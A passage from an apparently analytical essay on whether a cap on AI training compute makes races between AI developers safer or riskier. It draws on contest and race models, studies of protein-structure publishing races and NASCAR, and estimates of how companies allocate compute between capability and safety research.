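How much this matters again depends on how much luck affects who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that with public information, rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and cut safety to win. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. When the race is less decisive than that, public information makes it safer on average. However, that average includes pairs of rivals that are far apart,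 and a cap makes such pairs rarer.

They illustrate the argument with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear non-proliferation: low risk |

The space race is the closest parallel to rivals at a common cap. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. Afterwards he did, and after a failed attempt in December, the United States launched a satellite in January 1958. With missiles, by contrast, secrecy made the race worse. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States built quickly because it believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union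 had 4.

These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose all four, with only one for each combination, and each has other plausible explanations. South Africa's secret programme may have set off no race because few nearby countries could have joined one. The Sputnik case shows that a government sped up, but not that it took fewer precautions, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

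If the information effect is real, regulators could reduce it by having an inspector confirm that a company is below the limit without publishing how close it came. Rivals would still guess that a company with plenty of chips had used its full allowance, but they would be less certain.

### The other assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduces speed by *b* units instead, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*be*). When *b* is 0.5, the leader in the example takes complete precautions without a cap and has a safety level of 0.5 with a cap at 0.8. The percentages therefore depend on *b*, though without luck a tie still ends in disaster. If precautions don't reduce speed at all, which may be true of some work that makes a product more reliable, developers take all of them and the gap no longer affects safety.

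The model also assumes that the winner takes the prize. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives a share of its enormous profits to good causes, and show that this has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. Suppose developers promise half the prize to causes they value highly, so that they consider a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.8 then acts like one of 0.44, and the risk in the example falls from 50% to 10% without a cap and from 75% to 55% with a cap at 0.8. The risk under a cap is therefore lower when rivals mind coming second less, except at an exact tie in a race without luck.

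The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the example, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the trailing developer's is 0.1. If both deployed their systems at those levels, and either could independently cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. The risk would already be 95% without a cap, so a cap could add little to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the developers change their choices in response, and find that spreading responsibility makes them less careful. With an enmity of 0.8 and no information about capabilities, two rivals who contribute equally to overall safety each choose 60% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's counted. This is because each developer bears the full burden of its own care, while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

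Every developer in the model chooses once and can't react to the others. The model's prediction of certain disaster between evenly matched rivals depends on this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two identical firms that can see each other stop, and both stop once the danger is large enough relative to the profits. People also react to each other in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. That finding came from an exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses failed, so it needs to be replicated.

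Taking reactions into account doesn't always strengthen the case for a cap. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back from deploying early unless it catches up with the leader. A cap that helped it catch up could therefore lead it to deploy the technology before it knows how to make it safe.

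The model assumes that a weak system is as dangerous as a strong one, and this assumption matters most for a cap. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s* whatever the winner's capability, so a cap can only raise the risk by narrowing the gap, with no offsetting benefit from making AI less powerful. Multiplying 1 − *s* by the hazard *h* from the earlier toy calculation includes that benefit. In the race without luck, a cap at 0.6 doubles 1 − *s* from 0.5 to 1, so it lowers the risk of disaster only if it cuts the hazard by more than half. At *m* = 10 it has to cut the hazard by about a quarter, and at *m* = 5 by a little over a fifth.

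If the hazard has a threshold, a cap does better still. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a "safety range", the range of AI capability it can handle safely. Safety research extends this range. A cap that kept every developer within its existing range would prevent disaster however close the race was, provided that competition didn't make developers abandon safety methods they already had. In this case, the prediction that a cap raises the risk would be wrong even if the cap did lower safety investment.

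A developer in the model can't use its lead to finish early and then spend six months studying its system before releasing it. It chooses its precautions at the start, which slow it down. Bova and colleagues describe capability as how quickly a developer could build the AI without precautions, so the gap is more like a time margin than a capability margin.

Suppose the gap of 0.4 stands for the 8-month lead in the earlier examples, so that complete precautions take about 20 months. When most of the lead came from compute, the cap cut the margin to 4.4 months, which would raise the risk from 50% to about 72%. When most of the lead came from algorithms, the cap lengthened the margin to about 15 months, which would lower the risk to around 5%. Both figures assume that the cap doesn't change how long complete precautions take. The same cap can therefore make the leader much more or much less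 careful, depending on whether its lead came mostly from algorithms or from compute.

Both figures also depend on the assumption that the leader gives up its whole advantage for safety. In equilibrium, it takes so many precautions that its score is only just enough to win.

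## Why evenly matched rivals compete harder

In the precipice model, a developer's capability is fixed, so it can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. The leader's safety level, Δ/*e*, therefore falls as the gap narrows. Real developers can also speed up by hiring people, buying data or running more experiments. Economists who study contests have worked out how much effort rivals make when they are close and when they are far apart, and whether a spending limit reduces that effort.

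### The discouragement effect

A competitor that is far behind makes little effort because it will probably lose and waste whatever it spent. The leader can then win with little effort, so it relaxes as well. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. If the gap narrows, the weaker side has a real chance of winning and tries harder, and the stronger side can no longer relax without risking a loss.

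The standard model is an *all-pay contest*, in which everyone pays for their effort and the highest spender wins the prize. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the trailing developer. These values can also represent a difference in ability. If both developers value the prize at 100 but the trailing one pays 2.5 times as much for each unit of progress, it behaves as if the prize were worth 40.

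Neither side can settle on a fixed amount. If the leader always spent 20, its rival would spend 21 and win. In equilibrium both are unpredictable:

- The leader is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 40. A rival that spends *b* therefore wins with probability *b*/40, which is worth *b* to it, exactly what it paid.
- The trailing developer spends nothing 60% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 40. A leader that spends *b* wins with probability 0.6 + *b*/100, so its expected profit is 60 whatever it spends.

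The leader spends 20 on average and the trailing developer 8, for a total of 28, and the leader wins 80% of the time. In general, if the prize is worth *v*₁ to the leader and *v*₂ to its rival, the leader spends *v*₂/2 on average and the rival *v*₂²/(2*v*₁). These formulas come from Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, and give the following results when the prize is worth 100 to the leader:

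| Value to the trailing developer | Leader's average spending | Trailing developer's average spending | Total | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 70 | 35 | 24.5 | 59.5 | 65% |
| 40 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 80% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 95% |

Evenly matched rivals spend everything the prize is worth, while a leader with a very weak rival hardly has to spend at all.

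Real contests partly fit this pattern. In a study of programming contests, Boudreau, Helfat, Lakhani and colleagues (2012) cite evidence that people perform worse on average when they face a superstar. But the same research finds that people also perform worse against more competitors. A compute cap that brought several companies level with the leader would remove the superstar but add competitors, so it could raise or lower effort.

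### How a spending limit can raise spending

Che and Gale asked what happens if the law limits how much each lobbyist may spend competing for a political favour, such as a government contract.

Suppose the two sides value winning at 100 and 40, and the law limits each side's spending to 19. If both spend 19, they tie and each wins half the time. The weaker side's expected winnings are 20, so spending 19 is just worthwhile now that the leader can't outspend it. The leader would rather spend more, but its best option is also to spend 19, because it would certainly lose if it spent less. Total spending rises from 28 without the limit to 38 with it.

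A limit of 10 also makes both sides spend the maximum, but the total is only 20. For any limit *m* below *v*₂/2, which is 20 here, the total is 2*m*. Spending therefore rises only if

*v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/(4*v*₁) < *m* < *v*₂/2,

or between 14 and 20 in the example. A limit between 20 and 40 leaves average spending at 28. If both sides always spent a limit of 25, the weaker side would pay 25 for winnings of 20, so it still stays out some of the time. A limit above 40 changes nothing, because nobody wanted to spend that much.

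Total effort rises because the weaker side's spending increases from 8 to 19, while the leader's falls from 20 to 19. If the leader's system is the one most likely to cause a catastrophe, a rise in total effort is therefore a poor guide to what happens to the leader's safety work.

Che and Gale remark that limits on research and development could have the same effect, increasing total spending and bringing about the innovation sooner. If a compute cap worked this way, it would frustrate people who want a cap to slow AI down.

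However, the effect depends on a large gap between the rivals. If the prize is worth 44 to the leader and 40 to its rival, only a limit between about 19.1 and 20 raises total spending, and by at most 5%. In early 2026 the top AI companies were only a few months apart, so a cap could add little competition between first and second place.

A cap could also lead companies behind the two leaders to spend more. Suppose the prize is worth 36 to a third developer. Without a limit on spending, it stays out because it can't compete profitably with the other two. With a limit of 11, each of the three has a one-in-three chance of winning. That chance is worth 12 to the third developer, more than the 11 it would spend, so it joins. Total spending is then 33, whereas the same limit with only two developers would have reduced it to 22.

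The prediction also needs a contest without luck. In the simplest version of an older lobbying model by the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so the lower spender sometimes wins. The two models can be compared for values of 100 and 40:

| Limit | Total if the highest spender always wins | Total if the chance of winning is the share of spending |
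|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28.6 |
| 30 | 28 | 28.6 |
| 19 | 38 | 27.6 |
| 15 | 30 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |

When luck helps decide the winner, every limit that affects the leader reduces total spending. The weaker side still spends more in response, but only a little. At a limit of 15, its spending rises from 8.2 to 9.5, while the leader's falls from 20.4 to 15. Luck also made a cap less harmful in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so anyone who uses either model to oppose a cap has to argue that the AI race is close to a pure contest of resources.

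Who wins a tie also matters. Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying*, give the politician a preference for one side and find that tightening a binding limit then always reduces total spending. An AI company's existing customers could have a similar preference. If they stay with the leader whenever its rival's model is no better, a rival that can only match the leader has much less to gain from trying.

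A government may also have to set the limit before it knows how much each side values the prize. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* concludes that, in that case, a lower limit may raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the spending the government should expect beforehand. Che and Gale's result is therefore a reason to worry about particular pairs of rivals, but only a weak reason to expect caps to increase effort in general.

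### What happens when rivals can get round the limit

A strict limit stops the leader from outspending its rival, however much it is willing to pay. Kaplan and Wettstein point out in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (2006), a comment on the original paper, that real limits are seldom this strict. After Ehud Barak won Israel's 1999 election, his party paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance law. The University of Oregon spent $3 million on a football locker room to attract players it could not pay.

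They therefore let each side exceed the limit at an extra cost, and find that the perverse effect disappears. Each side in effect chooses the total cost it will bear, including any fines or inconvenience. If both face the same costs for each level of effort, the side that bears the larger total still makes the larger effective effort and wins. The limit changes how much effort a side can make for a given cost, but not who wins or how much cost each side is willing to bear.

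For example, suppose the limit is 10 and each unit above it costs twice as much. The two sides' total cost still averages 28, and the leader still wins 80% of the time. But their combined effective effort falls from 28 to about 20, because part of the cost now comes from getting round the limit. If effort means progress towards more powerful AI, progress slows and the leader keeps its advantage.

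In Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a reply in the same journal, the two economists accept this result but trace it to the assumption that both sides face the same costs. If costs differ, a limit can still narrow the gap even when it is possible to get round it. They define an *equalizing shift* as a change that makes it more expensive for the stronger side to match any effort that costs the weaker side a given amount. In symbols, if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of making an effort *x*, the shift raises

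*c*₁(*c*₂⁻¹(*a*))

for the amounts *a* that the weaker side might spend. They prove that such a shift never lowers the expected total cost, and raises it if the gap narrows at the highest effort the weaker side would make.

When both sides value the prize equally, the formula for total cost simplifies to the leader's cost of matching the largest effort its rival could profitably make. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both and each unit of progress costs the leader 40% of what it costs its rival. The total cost is 40, split equally between them. If a cap forces the leader to use less efficient methods, so that its cost per unit rises to 80% of its rival's, the total becomes 80. The leader's share rises from 20 to 40, although it makes no more progress on average. Its rival makes twice as much progress and wins 40% of the time instead of 20%.

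This result is more worrying for safety than the original one. Under a strict limit, the leader spent slightly less, but here it has to pay twice as much for the same progress, and some of that money could come from its safety budget.

Che and Gale describe a case that closely resembles a compute cap. Each side combines money with some other kind of effort, and the stronger side relies more on money because it is better at raising it. A limit on money that affects only the stronger side makes it switch to the other kind of effort, which is less efficient for it. Its rival remains as efficient as before, so the gap narrows and competition intensifies. The same reasoning applies to a leader that is ahead because it owns more chips, with training compute in place of money and research on algorithms in place of the other kind of effort.

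The theorem also implies the opposite result when the leader's strength is in algorithms and its rival relies more on compute. A cap then raises the rival's costs more than the leader's, so the gap widens and the total cost falls. For example, a cap that blocked xAI's Grok 4 but allowed OpenAI's GPT-5 would have hurt the company that was behind. In the contest models, as in the earlier estimates of the time margin, the effect of a cap therefore depends on where the lead comes from.

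The type of penalty also matters. In the reply's model, a fine leaves the expected total cost unchanged, because a company that raises money cheaply also pays its fines cheaply and so keeps its relative advantage. A penalty that is equally unpleasant for everyone, such as prison, reduces that advantage and increases the total cost. By this reasoning, a government that wants to enforce a compute cap without making rivals compete harder would do better with fines. But a rich company may ignore the cap if it can easily afford the fine.

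### When more effort means less safety

None of these contest models includes safety. Two more things must be true before harder competition reduces it.

If two developers have both reached a cap on training compute, the extra effort must go into something the cap doesn't restrict, such as improving algorithms, collecting better data, hiring each other's researchers or releasing products sooner. A rule that also restricts research on algorithms, as the MIRI draft does, leaves them fewer of these options.

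Extra competitive effort reduces safety investment only if it uses resources that safety work would otherwise have had. Moving safety researchers to algorithm development does this, but hiring more engineers with newly raised money does not. Some competitive effort even improves safety, for example when customers will pay more for a reliable product.

Time is the resource that most easily meets this second condition. While a company spends a month testing a finished model, a rival can usually release first, and money can't fully replace that month. A company that fears coming second could therefore enlarge its safety team and still shorten its testing period. The best field evidence on the subject concerns this choice of when to stop checking and publish.

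### Scientists racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, and rival teams usually can't see each other's progress. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to test whether competition makes scientists careless.

In the paper's model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but increases the risk that someone else publishes first. Scientists stop sooner if a rival is more likely to exist, if coming first is worth much more than coming second, or if rivals tend to start at about the same time. The last condition is the closest to what a compute cap would create, but the paper mainly uses its data to test the first.

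Structural biology suits such a test because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records the dates of each project and checks the quality of every result by computer. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's quality measures into one score: how detailed the experimental data were, how well the proposed shape fitted them, and how many parts of the shape were physically implausible. They counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited its own result for the same or a very similar protein before the first team's came out. This definition includes only races that lasted until both teams had nearly finished.

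Few scientists know for certain that they are in a race, so they respond to how likely they think it is. The study estimated this likelihood by predicting how often other scientists would cite each result, since important proteins should attract more rivals. The predictions used facts known in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein.

The main sample had 20,434 structures. Among those from ordinary university and company laboratories, Hill and Stein compared the 90th percentile of predicted importance with the 10th:

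- The important proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, compared with about 6% for the unimportant ones.
- Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 1.8 years between collecting the data and depositing the result.
- Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The difficulty of working on important proteins does not seem to fully explain the lower quality of that work. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality difference by only about a tenth. A better check came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map many different proteins. Their members care less about publishing first, and only about a fifth of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than four fifths for other laboratories. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work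 would have fallen on important proteins as much as it did for other laboratories, but it did not.

The quality of the structural-genomics groups' work fell much less on important proteins. Compared with these groups, ordinary laboratories rushed important proteins by more than four months, about 20% of the usual time, and the quality of their work was 0.4 standard deviations lower. On unimportant proteins, the two did work of about the same quality. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate because members of the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about publishing first.

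The more direct comparison is less convincing. Projects that ended in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost identical. Hill and Stein's explanation is that actual races are a noisy measure of the competition scientists feared. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. Projects on human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race, took about two months less, and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This estimate assumes that competition is the only reason for the difference in quality.

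A survey experiment supports the same conclusion without that assumption. Scientists in several fields read about an imaginary project, and those led to expect strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but these answers are consistent with the evidence from the archive.

Like these laboratories, AI developers gain from being first, hide unfinished work, and mostly decide for themselves when a result is good enough to release. The stakes differ, though. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish it, so coming second is far from a total loss. If scientists rush for a modest advantage, companies competing for a huge market might rush more.

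On the other hand, a careless AI developer would suffer from its own disaster, while a scientist who publishes a poor structure doesn't risk a catastrophe. Other teams can also correct a poor structure, and later work did recover most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could correct the worst AI accidents this way, so the same loss of care would be much more serious.

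Competition cut the time scientists spent by only about a fifth, whereas the precipice model without luck predicts that evenly matched rivals abandon every precaution. The study supports the direction of the incentive claim but gives little support to its most extreme form.

### Racing drivers with rivals close behind

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied NASCAR stock-car races, using crashes as a sign of risk-taking. Drivers crashed more often when they faced more "crowding from below", meaning that more competitors were capable of overtaking them in the contest.

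This measure captures closeness better than the protein study's does. It also matches what a compute cap would probably do in practice, which is put more companies close behind the leaders. But a crash is an ambiguous sign of carelessness, because one driver's mistake can wreck another's car. Drivers also choose their risks from moment to moment, in view of their rivals, whereas an AI company decides over months how much testing to do, and its rivals may never learn which tests it skipped.

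## How a compute limit shifts resources between speed and safety

A compute cap brings rivals closer together, and it also leaves any developer that reaches it with less compute to divide between making its models more capable and making them safe. That loss could change how careful the developer is even if its lead stayed the same.

### Dividing a smaller budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a scarce resource between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves the firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays the AGI.

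If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size; above that size, they expect to lose from achieving it but race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it competed, so it may as well try to win.

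According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but they make it more dangerous once the field grows past the critical size. A cap takes resources away, so by itself that loss should raise the risk in a small field and lower it in a crowded one.

A much simpler model than the paper's shows why. Suppose each developer spends a share *x* of its compute on speed, and its AGI then causes a disaster with probability *x*. The amount of compute it spends on speed determines its chance of building AGI in any given month. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, a disaster is worth −*D* to everyone, and gains and losses count for about 5% less for each year they are delayed.

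Extra speed raises a developer's own chance of winning and also brings AGI closer, whoever builds it. Developers who expect AGI to be good for them want it sooner, which gives them a reason to put more resources into speed. Plentiful compute weakens that reason because AGI will come soon anyway, so they can put more resources into safety. Developers who expect AGI to be bad for them want it later, which gives them a reason to hold back on speed, and plentiful compute weakens that reason too.

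In this example, the critical number of equal developers is

2 + 1/*D*.

The critical number of developers is three if a disaster is as bad as winning is good (*D* = 1), and six if developers consider a disaster only a quarter as bad. Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. Five equal developers would exceed the critical number if they considered a disaster more than a third as bad as winning is good.

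Real developers have unequal amounts of compute, and a cap that takes compute only from the leader also closes the gap. The table shows the two effects separately for *D* = 1. Before the cap, the leader could expect AGI in 15 months if it spent everything on speed, and each rival had a quarter of the leader's compute.

| Risk once AGI arrives | Leader has four times each rival's compute | Same total, shared equally | Everyone at the rivals' level |
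|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 18.9% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Five developers | 26.2% | 28.1% | 27.8% |

Dividing the same total compute equally raises the risk by about two points with either two or five developers. Cutting everyone's compute to the rivals' level then adds another point with two developers, but slightly lowers the risk with five. The cap has a much larger effect on timing. The average wait for AGI rises from 5.4 to 11.2 years with two developers, and from 2.4 to 3.6 years with five.

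These numbers come from invented assumptions. One of them, that risk depends on the *share* of compute that goes to safety, favours the cap because it means a developer with half the compute can be just as safe. If safety depends instead on the total amount of research done, losing compute does more harm.

A cap could also spread compute among more companies, if smaller developers buy the chips that the leader is no longer allowed to use. Suppose an industry has enough compute to expect AGI in a year if it used it all for speed. In the example, the risk is 12% if one developer owns all that compute, 21% if two share it equally and 28% if five do. The number of developers therefore matters more than the amount of compute each one has. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety, but a cap on its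 own neither limits the number of competitors nor supports those that remain.

Extra competitors can increase the danger even when they don't divide a fixed supply of compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each developer keeps its own compute as others join. Two developers put 11% of their compute into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. The figures are illustrative, and the 50% for three developers is an assumption.

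### When more expensive compute improves safety

A higher price for compute also leaves developers with less of it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price affects safety. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, according to two formulas:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

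The exponents β and α measure how quickly extra compute improves performance and safety, respectively. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, much as in Tullock's lobbying model.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of

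*c*^(α − θβ).

Using less compute for everything therefore makes disaster less likely when θβ is greater than α. Jensen and colleagues find that, for two identical developers, more expensive compute also makes disaster less likely under this condition, and more likely otherwise. They checked this by solving the model for many sets of parameter values but did not prove it in general.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so θ has to exceed 1 for a price rise to improve safety. A developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 4 to 1), and the price rise makes it halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, its chance rises to 83%. If θ is 0.5, its chance falls to 77%.

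Nobody has measured θ for the systems that worry people most. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 research in which harmless and helpful language models improved at similar rates as they grew. That is weak evidence about controlling a system more capable than its developers, because teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests doesn't show that anyone could tell what a much more powerful model is planning. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely.

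A price rise, unlike a cap, affects every developer and lets each keep buying compute. A cap that binds only the leader is closer to a price rise for the leader alone. When one developer is more productive than the other and the trade-off is strong, Jensen and colleagues find that helping the weaker one catch up leads both to cut corners on safety. When the trade-off is weak, a smaller gap can be better, because the weaker developer no longer has to neglect safety to compete.

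The size of the advantage matters too. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the other developer can no longer compete, but a small subsidy can make disaster more likely. By the same reasoning, a cap would do harm if it removed an overwhelming lead, but might help if it removed a modest one, like the leads among the top companies in early 2026.

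A price rise also makes safety research more expensive, while a cap on training need not restrict it. Suppose a cap in this model limits only the compute used for performance, and two identical developers both reach it. Any extra compute they use can then only improve safety, and their systems are easier to make safe because performance is lower. The cap therefore raises safety whenever θ is positive, even at values where a price rise would lower it.

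That result assumes the developers cannot compete in any other way. In practice, a cap on training runs leaves them most of their research compute, which they can still use to compete.

### What developers use their compute for

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending that went into the training runs that produced released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on R&D compute. It was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

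These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%.

Even so, a cap on single runs would restrict a small part of the research budget. Halving the size of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have freed about $250 million, or 5% of that $5 billion budget. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, without a cap, OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's research compute spending rose to a projected $9 billion. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably decided against a larger run because it would have taken more time and the company was under market pressure. A company can therefore shrink its largest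 run and still spend much more on getting ahead.

Experiments may take up more of the budget in future. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will devote 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to producing training data and 5–10% to running AI systems that do research. If that is right, how much a cap on single runs matters will depend largely on whether it counts the compute used to produce the training data.

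A developer with compute left over could also serve more customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes filings in which Anthropic describes its compute as one pool that it can direct to research or to customers, and states that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Such a company can profit from spare chips immediately by using them to serve customers. But Anthropic also warns that if its needs change, leased or specialised equipment may suit them poorly, so some chips meant for training might serve customers badly.

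Safety research gets much less compute than capability research. Gan reports Anthropic figures showing that safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. If a company used 6% of its research compute for safety and 10% for final runs, a cap that halved the final runs would free 5% of the total. Moving all of that to other capability research would increase that research by about 6%, while moving it all to safety would increase safety research by more than 80%.

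Under the cap, the company can still decide how much to invest in safety. Evenly matched rivals would probably use most of the freed compute for experiments and serving customers, unless a law or contract required otherwise.

### Capping one run or all development

A limit on all development compute frees far more resources, and how much it improves safety depends on how developers use them. Gan models a company during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, both judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

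Halving the compute used for capability research in this model extends the takeoff by only 4.1 months. Progress falls only to about 71% of its former pace because each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. The company's total compute also keeps doubling every six months, so the company reaches the later stages with more compute than it would have had at full speed.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. For example, a company learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Slower capability research therefore gives the company more time to learn before each new level of capability, which reduces risk even if all the freed compute goes to customers.

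The table applies these equations to several limits. It assumes that final runs take a tenth of capability research and that a given amount of compute contributes as much to progress in experiments as in a final run.

| Limit | Capability research | Safety research | Extra for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 0 | 75% |
| Final runs halved, freed compute goes to experiments | 50% | 5% | 0 | 75% |
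| Final runs halved, freed compute goes to safety | 47.5% | 7.5% | 0 | 69% |
| Development halved, including safety | 25% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 75% |
| Capability research halved, safety exempt | 25% | 5% | 25% | 66% |
| Capability research halved, safety doubled | 25% | 10% | 20% | 54% |

A limit that also covers safety research can therefore lose its whole benefit, because the company has more time to learn but learns more slowly. If the limit exempts safety research, the same cut in capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by nine percentage points, or by 21 if the company also doubles its safety research. Even the small amount of compute freed by a cap on final training runs would lower the probability by six points if it all went to safety research.

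These results depend on how productive safety research is. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If research were much less productive, a slower takeoff would mostly mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same equations, shows that a slower takeoff would increase the danger if developers learned nothing about safety.

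The table also lets the limit rise as the company's compute grows. A fixed FLOP limit would become stricter each year relative to what developers could otherwise use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A cap that held the company to its 2025 spending would have cut that by about two thirds, far more than any plausible cap on single runs. If the cap covered all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, the company would have had to choose between revenue and research, and safety work would have competed with both for compute.

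Exempting safety research from the limit would protect it from such a choice, but inspectors would have to be able to tell which work qualifies. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but that safety research is harder to tell apart from capability research, and that real safety work can also make models more capable. A company at the limit would have a strong reason to describe its experiments as safety research.

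## Whether trailing developers cut corners to catch up

The race models so far mostly concern how a smaller gap affects the leader's caution. But a company that expects to lose may release a system it doesn't understand, because that is its only chance of winning. If catching up removed that temptation, a cap that closes the gap could make the race safer.

### Waiting to learn or gambling now

In a preliminary 2022 paper, Stafford and colleagues model this choice for two rival states and a technology that could harm both. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to wait or to use the technology in an attempt to win the race.

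An attempt can win, cause a disaster for both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A state can use the most capable version it knows how to build or a less capable one it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. If both states make an attempt in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first. If the versions are equal, a coin toss decides the order.

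Winning is worth 0 to a state, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the state's enmity towards its rival. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

The following example uses invented numbers. Each state has a 5% chance per period of moving up a level, and its attempts turn out as follows:

| Attempt | Wins | Disaster | Nothing happens |
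|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 state, basic version | 3% | 12% | 85% |
| Level 2 state, basic version | 12% | 3% | 85% |
| Level 2 state, advanced version | 13% | 12% | 75% |

The basic version is four times as likely to cause a disaster when a level 1 state uses it, because that state has only just learned to build it.

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the trailing state is at level 1, and the trailing state is certain to lose if it waits. Waiting is then worth −*e*. An attempt ends the race with probability *p*, and this includes a probability *r* of disaster. If nothing happens, the trailing state loses later anyway. The attempt is therefore worth −*r* − (1 − *p*)*e*, which is better than waiting when

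*pe* > *r*.

With *p* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.12, the trailing state gambles if its enmity is above 0.8. Solving the whole race raises the threshold to about 0.84, because a state that waits still has some chance of catching up.

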